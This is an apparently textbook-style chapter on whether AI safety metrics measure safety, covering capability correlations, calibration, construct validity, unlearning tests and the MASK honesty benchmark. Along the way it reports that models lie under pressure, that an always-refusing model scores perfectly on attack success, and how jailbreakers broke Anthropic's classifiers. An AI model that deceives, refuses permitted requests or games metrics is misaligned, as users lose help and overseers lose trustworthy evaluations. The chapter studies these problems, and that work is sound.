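The correction depends on ordinary models following a trend, which they don't do on some tests. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network, ResNet-50, got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 do little better than chance on it, while the scores of more accurate models rise steeply with standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore fit separate lines for models below and above ResNet-50's accuracy.

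*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that ordinary training gives almost no robustness to small adversarial changes to pixels, whatever the model's standard accuracy. The robustness score expected from accuracy alone is therefore close to zero, which leaves hardly anything to subtract.

On some tests, models with higher standard accuracy do worse. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) gives examples. It also addresses a related problem, that models trained on different data may not fall on the same line, by predicting accuracy on the new photographs from several standard tests instead of one. A team should plot the ordinary models before using a line to correct its own result.

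### Which safety metrics follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues asked how closely existing safety metrics follow general capability. The title is their term for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. Their method for language models has five steps:

1. Put the models' scores on ordinary capability tests in a table B, with one row per model and one column per test. They used 26 chat models and 12 tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
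2. Rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test counts more because of its units.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the set of weights on the tests that spreads the models out most. For the chat models, this single direction accounted for 70.8% of the variance in all the scores.
4. Multiply each model's row by these weights to get its capabilities score, (B · PC₁)ᵢ for model i. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
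5. Rank the models by capabilities score and by the safety metric, with higher always meaning safer, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models in the same order on both lists except that the top two have swapped places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed ones give −100%.

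For vision models, Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score. For comparison, they note that mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low.

| Safety metric | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
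|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Classifying difficult natural photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
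| Gradient-based attack on ImageNet | Withstanding small changes to pixels | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it studied were closely correlated with capability. On TruthfulQA, training compute predicted a model's rank about as well as the capabilities score did, with a correlation of 83.1%. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model.

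A metric's name is a poor guide to where it falls in this table. ImageNet-A and the gradient-based attack both count as tests of adversarial robustness, but their correlations differ by nearly 140 points. AdvGLUE, a set of language tasks with typos and reworded sentences, had a correlation of 65.5%, close to the 61.7% for the tasks it was based on, so the alterations hardly separated it from an ordinary language test.

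With only 26 models, these correlations are imprecise. The approximate 95% intervals are about 60% to 92% for TruthfulQA, −9% to 65% for Discrim-Eval, and −62% to 14% for the weakest of the three jailbreak correlations (−28.4%). The last two correlations could plausibly be zero, and the one for Discrim-Eval could also be well above the 40% mark. The true uncertainty is larger because several of the models come from the same developers. The jailbreak prompts were also designed on other models, so those correlations may not hold for attacks adapted to each model.

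### Two metrics for calibration

Calibration has the clearest case of two metrics for the same goal giving different answers. Ren and colleagues compared both metrics with accuracy across models:

| Metric | Language models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

The reason is in the mathematics. Let c be the model's confidence in its top answer and a(c) the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. The Brier score for those answers splits into two parts:

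Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c)).

The first part is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part is the refinement term, which does not depend on how well the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy and shrinks as that accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 85% of the time.

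| | Right 60% of the time | Right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% | 95% |
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.010 |
| Refinement part | 0.240 | 0.128 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.138 |
| RMS calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 |

The Brier score favours the second model, which is overconfident by ten points, because it is more accurate. RMS calibration error favours the first.

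But the refinement term also measures something useful for safety. Take a third model that is also right 60% of the time. It gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 30%, and both figures are accurate. Its RMS calibration error is 0, like that of the model that always states 60%, but its users know which half of the answers to check. Only the refinement term reflects this difference, falling from 0.24 to 0.15. The mushroom team would much prefer the third model. Reporting the two parts separately, along with accuracy, avoids having to choose between the metrics.

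### How much the correlations prove

A capabilities correlation is measured for a metric across a group of models, so it is weak evidence about any particular method. Suppose a team applies a method to one chat model and raises its TruthfulQA score by eight points, while its scores on ordinary tests stay the same. The result is a model B in the earlier chart, and the 81.2% correlation across other models is no reason to doubt the gain. Ren and colleagues accept a version of this point when they say the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

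Ren and colleagues argue that researchers don't stick to comparisons that control for general capability. Early work on blurred and noisy images used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work moved away from them. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of questions with clear answers only as a contrast to its ambiguous ones. This set has a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, but Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety result. Ren and colleagues concede that researchers have followed the norm more closely in anomaly detection, where they commonly keep the model fixed, but expect pressure to break it whenever capability alone can raise a popular metric.

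This is a good argument for designing safety metrics that capability doesn't affect. It matters less to someone judging a single paper, who can compare the model's general capabilities before and after the method is applied. If the paper doesn't report them, a high correlation between the safety metric and general capabilities is a reason for suspicion.

A low correlation doesn't show that a metric is good, as Ren and colleagues also say. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

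If a better classifier stops the mushroom app from mistaking a death cap for something edible, the user is just as safe as if a better detector had done so. Why, then, should a gain count for less because it came through capability? Ren and colleagues reply that the same rise in capability can increase other risks, and they point to the WMDP results, where more capable models knew more that would help someone build a weapon. They add that if a problem shrinks as models grow, safety researchers would do better to work on problems that remain.

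The first reply is persuasive for general-purpose language models but weak for a mushroom classifier, because the classifier can't help anyone build a weapon. The second is about how researchers should spend their time, and a problem that larger models will solve in three years can still hurt people in the meantime. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue similarly against advancing capabilities to study future safety problems, because many other people are already advancing them. It seems fair for the mushroom team to claim the whole rise from 0.88 to 0.93 as an improvement in the app, provided that the team credits only 0.01 to the new method.

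#### Later tests with more models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested benchmarks for language-model agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They found that a benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how it is scored. For example, R-Judge shows a model records of agents' actions and asks whether each record is safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, the usual R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the same answers were scored by the share of safe records correctly judged safe, the correlation was only 0.16.

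The choice of models mattered too. That correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models. Between R-Judge and another benchmark, AgentHarm, the correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

They also found a weak positive correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks (0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41), whereas Ren and colleagues had found a negative one. The two studies used different models, prompts and capability tests, so neither refutes the other. But a correlation from 2024 is poor evidence about 2026 models, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring these correlations again as training methods change.

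Wang and colleagues corrected for capability with partial correlations. They ranked the models on two safety tests and on capability, removed the part of each safety ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what was left. AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests therefore seem to measure something that differs between equally capable models. As the team points out, that may be only willingness to comply with harmful requests, and agreement here doesn't extend to safety in general. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that safety benchmarks agree with each other less than capability benchmarks do.

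### Gains that cost usefulness

A safety metric can also improve because a model has become less capable. Weaker models get safer scores on WMDP, so a method that only damaged a model would appear to make it safer. Similarly, an agent that attempts a harmful task in AgentHarm and fails gets a safer score than one that succeeds. A model that refuses every request is useless, but its attack success rate is zero, the best possible result.

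Such a model can even beat real ones. On R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, and the usual score is F1, which combines precision p and recall r as 2pr/(p + r). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690.

Wang and colleagues found that the program scored higher than five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program would score only 0.5, the chance level, if the benchmark averaged the accuracy on safe records with the accuracy on unsafe records.

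Correcting for capability doesn't catch this fault and can make it worse. Suppose a method reduces the mushroom classifier's accuracy from 70% to 50% and its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.83. The line predicts an AUROC of 0.80 at 50% accuracy, so the corrected gain is 0.03, even though both the classifier and the detector have become worse.

Taori and colleagues anticipated this and added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy that a method produces on the new photographs. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive. On one of their tests, which counts a model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames, models with adversarial training had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, a large gain by the study's standards. But among those based on ResNet-50, average relative robustness was −8.5 points. These models had lost so much ordinary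 accuracy that the line predicted even worse results than they got.

#### A study that reports both sides

Anthropic has published the benefits and drawbacks of its Constitutional Classifiers together. These filter the inputs and outputs of its Claude models and are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on the first prototype, none of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so it may not have been practical to use.

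Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives these results for an improved version:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of users' requests | Baseline | +0.38 points |
| Computing cost | Baseline | +23.7% |

In a public test soon afterwards, one participant found a universal jailbreak, so the 4.4% did not fully describe the benefit. The effect on refusals was also uncertain. Anthropic describes the increase as not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but it could still be real, because a symmetric interval around 0.38 that includes zero also extends to at least 0.76.

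Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are jailbreak attempts like those in the test. The classifiers would stop about 82 that would otherwise have succeeded and refuse about 3,800 harmless requests. A developer might accept that to block help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, but probably not to block mild insults.

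*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers the successor and compares four systems. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost of the classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Requests refused in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
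| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system is the cheapest and has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but it refuses slightly more requests than the two systems above it in the table. Readers can see this tradeoff only because the table includes all three figures.

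The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop, from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their version of the previous generation. The second comparison seems fairer because both figures come from the same study, while the 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model in an earlier sample.

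The difference in vulnerability rates is weaker evidence than it looks. The final system's rate is about a quarter of the previous generation's, but it is based on a single discovered vulnerability. If both systems were equally easy to break, the final one would still have done at least this much better about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the difference between the first two protected models to matter much. They changed the questions and the rewards for attackers partway through the series. These doubts don't affect the finding that the computation required fell, because the fall was so large.

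Cunningham and colleagues also made benefit and cost easier to compare. Before people attacked the first two systems, the team set both to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so neither could look more robust just by refusing more of them. Researchers do the same when they compare anomaly detectors by TPR at a fixed FPR, and other teams could do it for any defence with an adjustable threshold. The match was only approximate in practice, because on Anthropic's own traffic the first system refused almost twice as many requests as the second.

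## Whether the metric measures the safety goal

A team can use a fair baseline, collect enough data and hold general capability constant, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl set it out in 1955. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. Safety, honesty and harmlessness are constructs.

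### From a concept to a score

Chouldechova and colleagues divide measurement into four stages. Researchers start with a broad concept, turn it into a precise definition, build a test from it, and run the test to get a score.

| Stage | Honest language model | Mushroom app |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Honesty | People don't get poisoned |
| Precise definition | The model doesn't contradict its own beliefs in order to mislead | The app never gives a poisonous mushroom the name of an edible one |
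| Test | 1,500 scenarios that put pressure on the model to lie | Photographs of known and unknown species |
| Score | Share of scenarios without a lie | AUROC |

In the mushroom example, the definition is about poisonous species, but the score, AUROC, gives a harmless unknown species the same weight as a deadly one. A new detector could therefore raise AUROC by catching more harmless species while missing as many deadly ones as before. The team could fix this by also reporting the true positive rate for poisonous species alone.

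A definition can also be precise but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this test without error, but the score would have nothing to do with safety. More data or a better judge can't fix a bad definition. Chouldechova and colleagues add that most jailbreak studies treat safety as refusing harmful prompts, which other researchers increasingly question. For instance, a flat refusal may not make someone who tells a chatbot about plans for self-harm any safer.

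For some harms, specialists disagree about the definition. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, and his team needed training sessions and several rounds of labelling to get consistent answers. Another thought such disagreement is part of the concept, because people in different cultures recognise different stereotypes. If she is right, a team that drops every disputed case gets more consistent labels but measures a narrower concept.

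### Four ways to check a test

These four ways to check construct validity seem the most useful for safety metrics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists these and others.

| Kind of validity | Question | Safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover every important part of the concept? | A jailbreak test made up of single messages leaves out attacks spread over a conversation |
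| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other tests of the same concept? | Models that refuse most often on one set of harmful requests also do so on another |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from tests of other concepts? | An honesty score doesn't simply follow general knowledge |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict later results in real use? | Models with a lower attack success rate give fewer harmful answers after release |

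A test can pass one check and fail another. Two "honesty" tests that both measured general knowledge would have convergent validity, because they would agree closely with each other, but they would lack discriminant validity. The capabilities correlations in the previous section check discriminant validity against general capability. Checking content validity usually requires someone who knows the subject to look at the items. For example, reviewers found normal images among the anomalies in standard test sets.

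Bean and colleagues had 29 experts use these ideas to review papers on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions, including those of "harmlessness", were open to dispute. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

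Most of these benchmarks test capabilities, and only about 8% concern alignment. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Two of their eight recommendations are especially relevant to safety metrics. One is to test side skills separately, so that a model doesn't get a bad safety score because it failed to follow the answer format. The other is to read the failures and ask what caused them. If most of the mushroom detector's misses are sharp photographs and most of its catches are blurred ones, it is probably detecting blur.

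### Do safety benchmarks agree with each other?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues, applies the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capabilities. The team ran 53 models on the benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one's makers said it measured, and then correlated the models' rankings on every pair. They dropped eight benchmarks, either because the best models barely outscored the middle ones or because answer formatting distorted the rankings.

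Scores on benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, consistently correlated with each other. Scores on benchmarks for refusal, bias and "safety detection" (telling safe content from unsafe) often did not, and many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. A model near the top on one refusal benchmark may therefore be near the bottom on another, so a better score on one is weak evidence that a method improves refusal in general.

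Several concepts also did poorly on the discriminant check. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with each other, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

#### The effect of the scoring format

Desai and colleagues also asked whether benchmarks agree because they share a concept or a format. They sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a label, and free answers scored by a language model. In a regression that included both factors, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they used only two formats, scored by a language model or not, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept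 disappeared.

Tests of bias showed the same pattern. A benchmark's results for gender were more similar to its own results for race than to another benchmark's results for gender.

A method that only made a model better at multiple-choice questions could appear to improve several kinds of safety if the benchmarks for them were all multiple-choice. To guard against this, a team can test its method on two benchmarks that measure the same concept in different formats. If the score improves on only one of them, the model may just have become better at that format.

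#### A bias test that follows reasoning

The clearest case is BBQ, the social bias test mentioned earlier. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or just because it reasons badly.

The rankings suggest that this second explanation matters. On average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. A company could raise its BBQ accuracy by training a model to reason better, then report the gain as a reduction in bias.

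Some benchmarks pass this check. OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any group of capability benchmarks. Refusal and over-refusal scores were also strongly negatively correlated, as one would expect if many models get better refusal scores by refusing more of everything.

#### What weak agreement means

Desai and colleagues accept that safety benchmarks can agree weakly and still be well made, because a safety concept may have many sides. They compare this to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score is useful even though it adds up five signs that need not go together. Refusal may be similar. A developer could train a model to refuse help with weapons but neglect to train it on harassment, and two sound benchmarks, one for each topic, would then disagree about that model.

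This seems a fair defence of the refusal benchmarks. But if refusal has many sides, a single score can't represent them all, and a claim should name the kind of refusal that improved. The defence explains less about BBQ. If bias has many sides, bias tests could disagree with each other, but that doesn't explain why one of them agrees better with reasoning tests.

The strong agreement among capability benchmarks also calls for some caution, because the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and the largest beat the smallest on almost everything. The team acknowledges as a limitation that it did not subtract this general ability. The findings still held when the team analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

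### What safety benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues reviewed safety benchmarks by reading the papers, without running the benchmarks. They searched machine learning, language-processing and AI ethics conferences, along with preprints, for papers that mentioned "benchmark" and a safety term such as "alignment", "bias" or "red teaming". They read the matching papers in batches until they found no new patterns, which happened after about 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to make sure.

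| Finding | Share of 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Test only risks that researchers had already identified | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass or fail rates | 79% |
| Test single, isolated exchanges | 68% |
| Base definitions or metrics on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 38% |
| State which risks the benchmark covers | 34% |

Stopping at this point is a reasonable way to find the common problems, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. The 68% mainly reflects problems with content validity. For example, the probes for Gemini missed a far larger share of attacks spread over several turns than of short ones.

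Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations in three groups. On coverage, benchmark makers should list the risks they leave out, search for new kinds of failure and treat known machine learning problems, such as handling unfamiliar data, as safety problems. On risk, they should account for how often each kind of request occurs, justify any severity scale and report uncertainty. On measurement, they should define each harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record the exact versions of everything they use, draw test cases from real use, and revise the benchmark with the people it concerns.

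#### From refusal rates to exposure

One recommendation comes with a formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real prompts in that category.

The table applies it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the shares from the WildChat collection of real chats. The paper's main text swaps the results for violence and sexual content, so the table uses the numbers in the appendix.

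| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real prompts | Answers per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates differ by 17 points, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about a thousand. Improving refusals on self-harm could therefore prevent far fewer answers than the same improvement on sexual content.

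The estimate assumes that the model refuses real prompts as often as test prompts in the same category, but we don't know whether it does. It also counts every answer equally, although one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than thousands of sexual stories.

Yu and colleagues roughly estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized service using GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of prompts that look like jailbreaks (1%), the share of failures that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million prompts a year and average damages of $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, which they report as roughly $10,000. If all five numbers were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 243. They present the estimate as an illustration, and it is useful mainly because it shows every assumption needed to get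 from the score to the harm.

They also built a small benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times larger for the GPT model, largely because the team assumed that 59% of these teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude. The burden estimate helps show where an improvement would reach the most people, but a lower burden doesn't mean the less popular model is safer for the person using it.

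### Unlearning: removed or merely hidden?

Unlearning methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Researchers often measure how well they work with WMDP, where a good result is a score that falls to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

A model can score 25% because it no longer has the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it on questions like these. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly removed knowledge from models that had passed such tests, often with a little further training.

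The safety goal determines whether a method must remove dangerous knowledge or can just hide it. If a company keeps its model private and wants to stop users from getting dangerous answers, hiding the knowledge may be enough, as long as no prompt brings it back. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can train it further, so the goal requires that restoring the knowledge be about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it.

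For this second goal, ordinary WMDP accuracy has the same weakness as robust accuracy under a poor attack. Plain questions reveal only some of what the model knows, and a stronger method may reveal more. A better test would train each model a little further and then ask again. Suppose that a team got these results:

| Model | WMDP accuracy | After brief further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 66% |
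| Unlearning method A | 26% | 61% |
| Unlearning method B | 26% | 31% |
| Model that never saw the dangerous material | 26% | 30% |

The usual metric can't distinguish A from B. The second test suggests that A mostly hid the knowledge, while B left the model close to one that never had it. The last row is the right baseline because any model can learn something new from further training. Training a model that never had the knowledge from scratch is expensive, so most teams could do it only for small models. The extra training material must not contain the test's answers, or the test would measure what the model just learned from that material.

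Another problem with WMDP is that its multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise facts, whereas someone who wants to build a weapon needs practical help with planning and correcting mistakes. A team should therefore add tasks closer to the real work. It should also check that the model still answers harmless biology questions.

### Honesty and accuracy

Developers have often used truthfulness tests such as TruthfulQA to measure honesty. These tests check whether a model's answers are true, which depends on both the model's knowledge and whether its answers match its beliefs.

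The poverty rate in the United States was 11.4% in 2020. If a model believes the rate was 15% and says so, it is honest but wrong, whereas a model that believes the correct figure but puts 5% in a press release is lying. A truthfulness test would mark both answers as false, and the first model's score would improve if it learned more facts.

The MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues, described in the first section, separates honesty from accuracy by checking a model's statements against its own beliefs. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

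The negative figure is harder to interpret because MASK doesn't count a lie when a model has no consistent belief, and smaller models have consistent beliefs less often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50 of 100 scenarios and a large one in 90, and both contradict 40% of their beliefs. The small model lies 20 times and the large one 36 times, so their honesty scores are 80% and 64%, even though they lie equally often when they have a consistent belief.

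A "normalised" score that leaves out the scenarios without a belief would be 60% for both. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a language model for coding, gives both scores. When Ren and colleagues varied the metric, the correlations were slightly weaker but still negative, so they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

#### Does MASK measure honesty?

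Ren and colleagues checked the MASK labels by asking GPT-4o, in a new message meant to remove the pressure to lie, whether it had just lied. Excluding evasive answers, its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. This is some evidence of convergent validity, though a model's own account is not an independent test.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) criticises MASK for checking only one proposition in each scenario, because a model may tell the truth about that proposition and lie about something else. When another language model read the whole transcript, it often found lies in answers that MASK had labelled honest. The paper considers this less serious when researchers compare models, because large differences should still be visible. That reasoning applies to testing a method only if MASK misses a similar share of lies with and without the method.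 A method that shifted a model's lies to claims MASK doesn't check would raise the score without making the model lie less.

MASK also has six kinds of scenario, and a method may help with some more than others. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a technique that adjusts a model's internal signals raised the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. The gains were largest where the facts were well known or stated in the prompt, and smaller where the prompt encouraged the model to invent statistics. It would therefore be safer to claim that the technique makes the model more honest about known facts than that it makes the model more honest in general.

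A high score can include many evasive responses. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard on 500 private scenarios, shows top scores of about 96%, but it also reports that 25% to 35% of responses are evasive or come from models without a clear belief. If that range still holds for the leading models, they are openly honest in only about 61% to 71% of cases. Scores from other sources may not be comparable, since xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) uses a modified version of the dataset.

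### Do the scores predict failures in use?

Of the four kinds of validity, predictive validity is the most important for a safety claim and has the least evidence. A direct study would compare several models' safety scores from before release with their failure rates afterwards, for example failures per million conversations. If the metric is useful, models with better scores should fail less often.

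Such studies of safety scores appear to be very rare. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers seldom check benchmarks of any kind against the outcomes they are supposed to represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and mentions models that made more errors in use than others with similar benchmark scores.

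One comparison from the previous section comes close, though it concerns over-refusal. Anthropic matched the refusal rates of two filters on public chats, but on the company's own traffic, one refused almost twice as many requests as the other. The test on public chats correctly predicted that both filters would refuse very few requests, but it did not predict the difference between them.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with their behaviour in a game in which one player has to deceive the rest. It found no significant correlation between honesty on MASK and success as the deceiver. This is weak evidence against MASK, because with 12 models a correlation has to reach nearly 0.6 to be significant in the usual two-sided test. MASK also deliberately excludes games in which players expect deception, and a model that is honest in its work can still be good at deceiving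 players in such a game.

There are practical reasons for the lack of studies. Only developers and large customers have the conversation logs, and someone has to judge which conversations went wrong. Models also have different users, so one model may fail more often than another because more people attack it. And if developers hold back models with bad scores, the released models will all have similar scores, which makes even a good metric look like a poor predictor.

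Developers could avoid some of these problems by testing a method on live traffic. They could randomly assign half of conversations to the new safeguard and half to the old one, then compare the failures. Random assignment would make the two groups comparable, and the results would show whether a gain on the benchmark carried over to real use. But the test could be unethical if the failure is severe, and it would need an enormous number of conversations if the failure is rare.

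### Is an imperfect metric better than none?

Supporters of benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a rough measure is better than intuition. There is a simple calculation in their favour. Suppose that a metric has a correlation r with true safety across a set of possible methods, and that both follow bell curves. If a developer compares two methods and picks the one with the higher score, the chance of picking the safer one is

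1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Correlation with true safety | Chance of picking the safer method |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | 44% |

Choosing by a metric with a correlation of only 0.2 is still better than tossing a coin, and many small choices made this way can add up to real progress. But if the correlation is negative, every decision based on the metric is more likely to be wrong than right. Without predictive studies, nobody knows which row of the table applies.

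Critics add that a weak metric can take attention away from better evidence. Yu and colleagues warn that good scores create a false sense of security. They compare the risk with fairness research, where convenient technical definitions drew attention away from wider questions of justice. Li and colleagues interviewed five industry developers, who said that their own safety evaluations relied on attacks by testers, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. Five people can't represent an industry. Such internal evidence is closer to real use than benchmarks are, but outsiders can't check it.

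If a metric's errors are mostly random, they slow progress without changing its direction. But if the score also rises with something developers already want, such as better reasoning, they may improve that instead and believe they have solved the safety problem. BBQ accuracy has this second fault, and so does TruthfulQA when people use it to measure honesty. Discriminant checks can detect this fault before anyone has deployment data, so they are probably the best use of a small budget.

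A public metric also lets outsiders hold a developer to its own limits. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic's blog post, points out that xAI had set a limit of 50% for its models' dishonesty rate on MASK. A week later, the company announced Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI replied, in effect, that the metric wasn't valid for this product because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. That could be true, but showing it would require evidence on whether MASK scores predict dishonesty in coding agents, and nobody seems to have published any.

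## What happens when a metric is optimised

A metric that tracks harm well may stop doing so once people use it to choose or train systems. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart originally claimed, in 1975, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it for control.

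*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a metric makes it diverge from the goal. In the regressional case, the metric equals the goal plus random error. Picking the highest score selects for luck as well as quality, so the winner's true quality is usually lower than its score. A team has this problem if it tests 20 versions of a jailbreak defence and publishes the best result.

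In the extremal case, a relationship that holds for ordinary systems fails for extreme ones. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Among ordinary language models, a lower score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, generally means the model has less of that knowledge. But a method that pushes the score as low as possible could take it well below chance, which would suggest that the model still has the knowledge.

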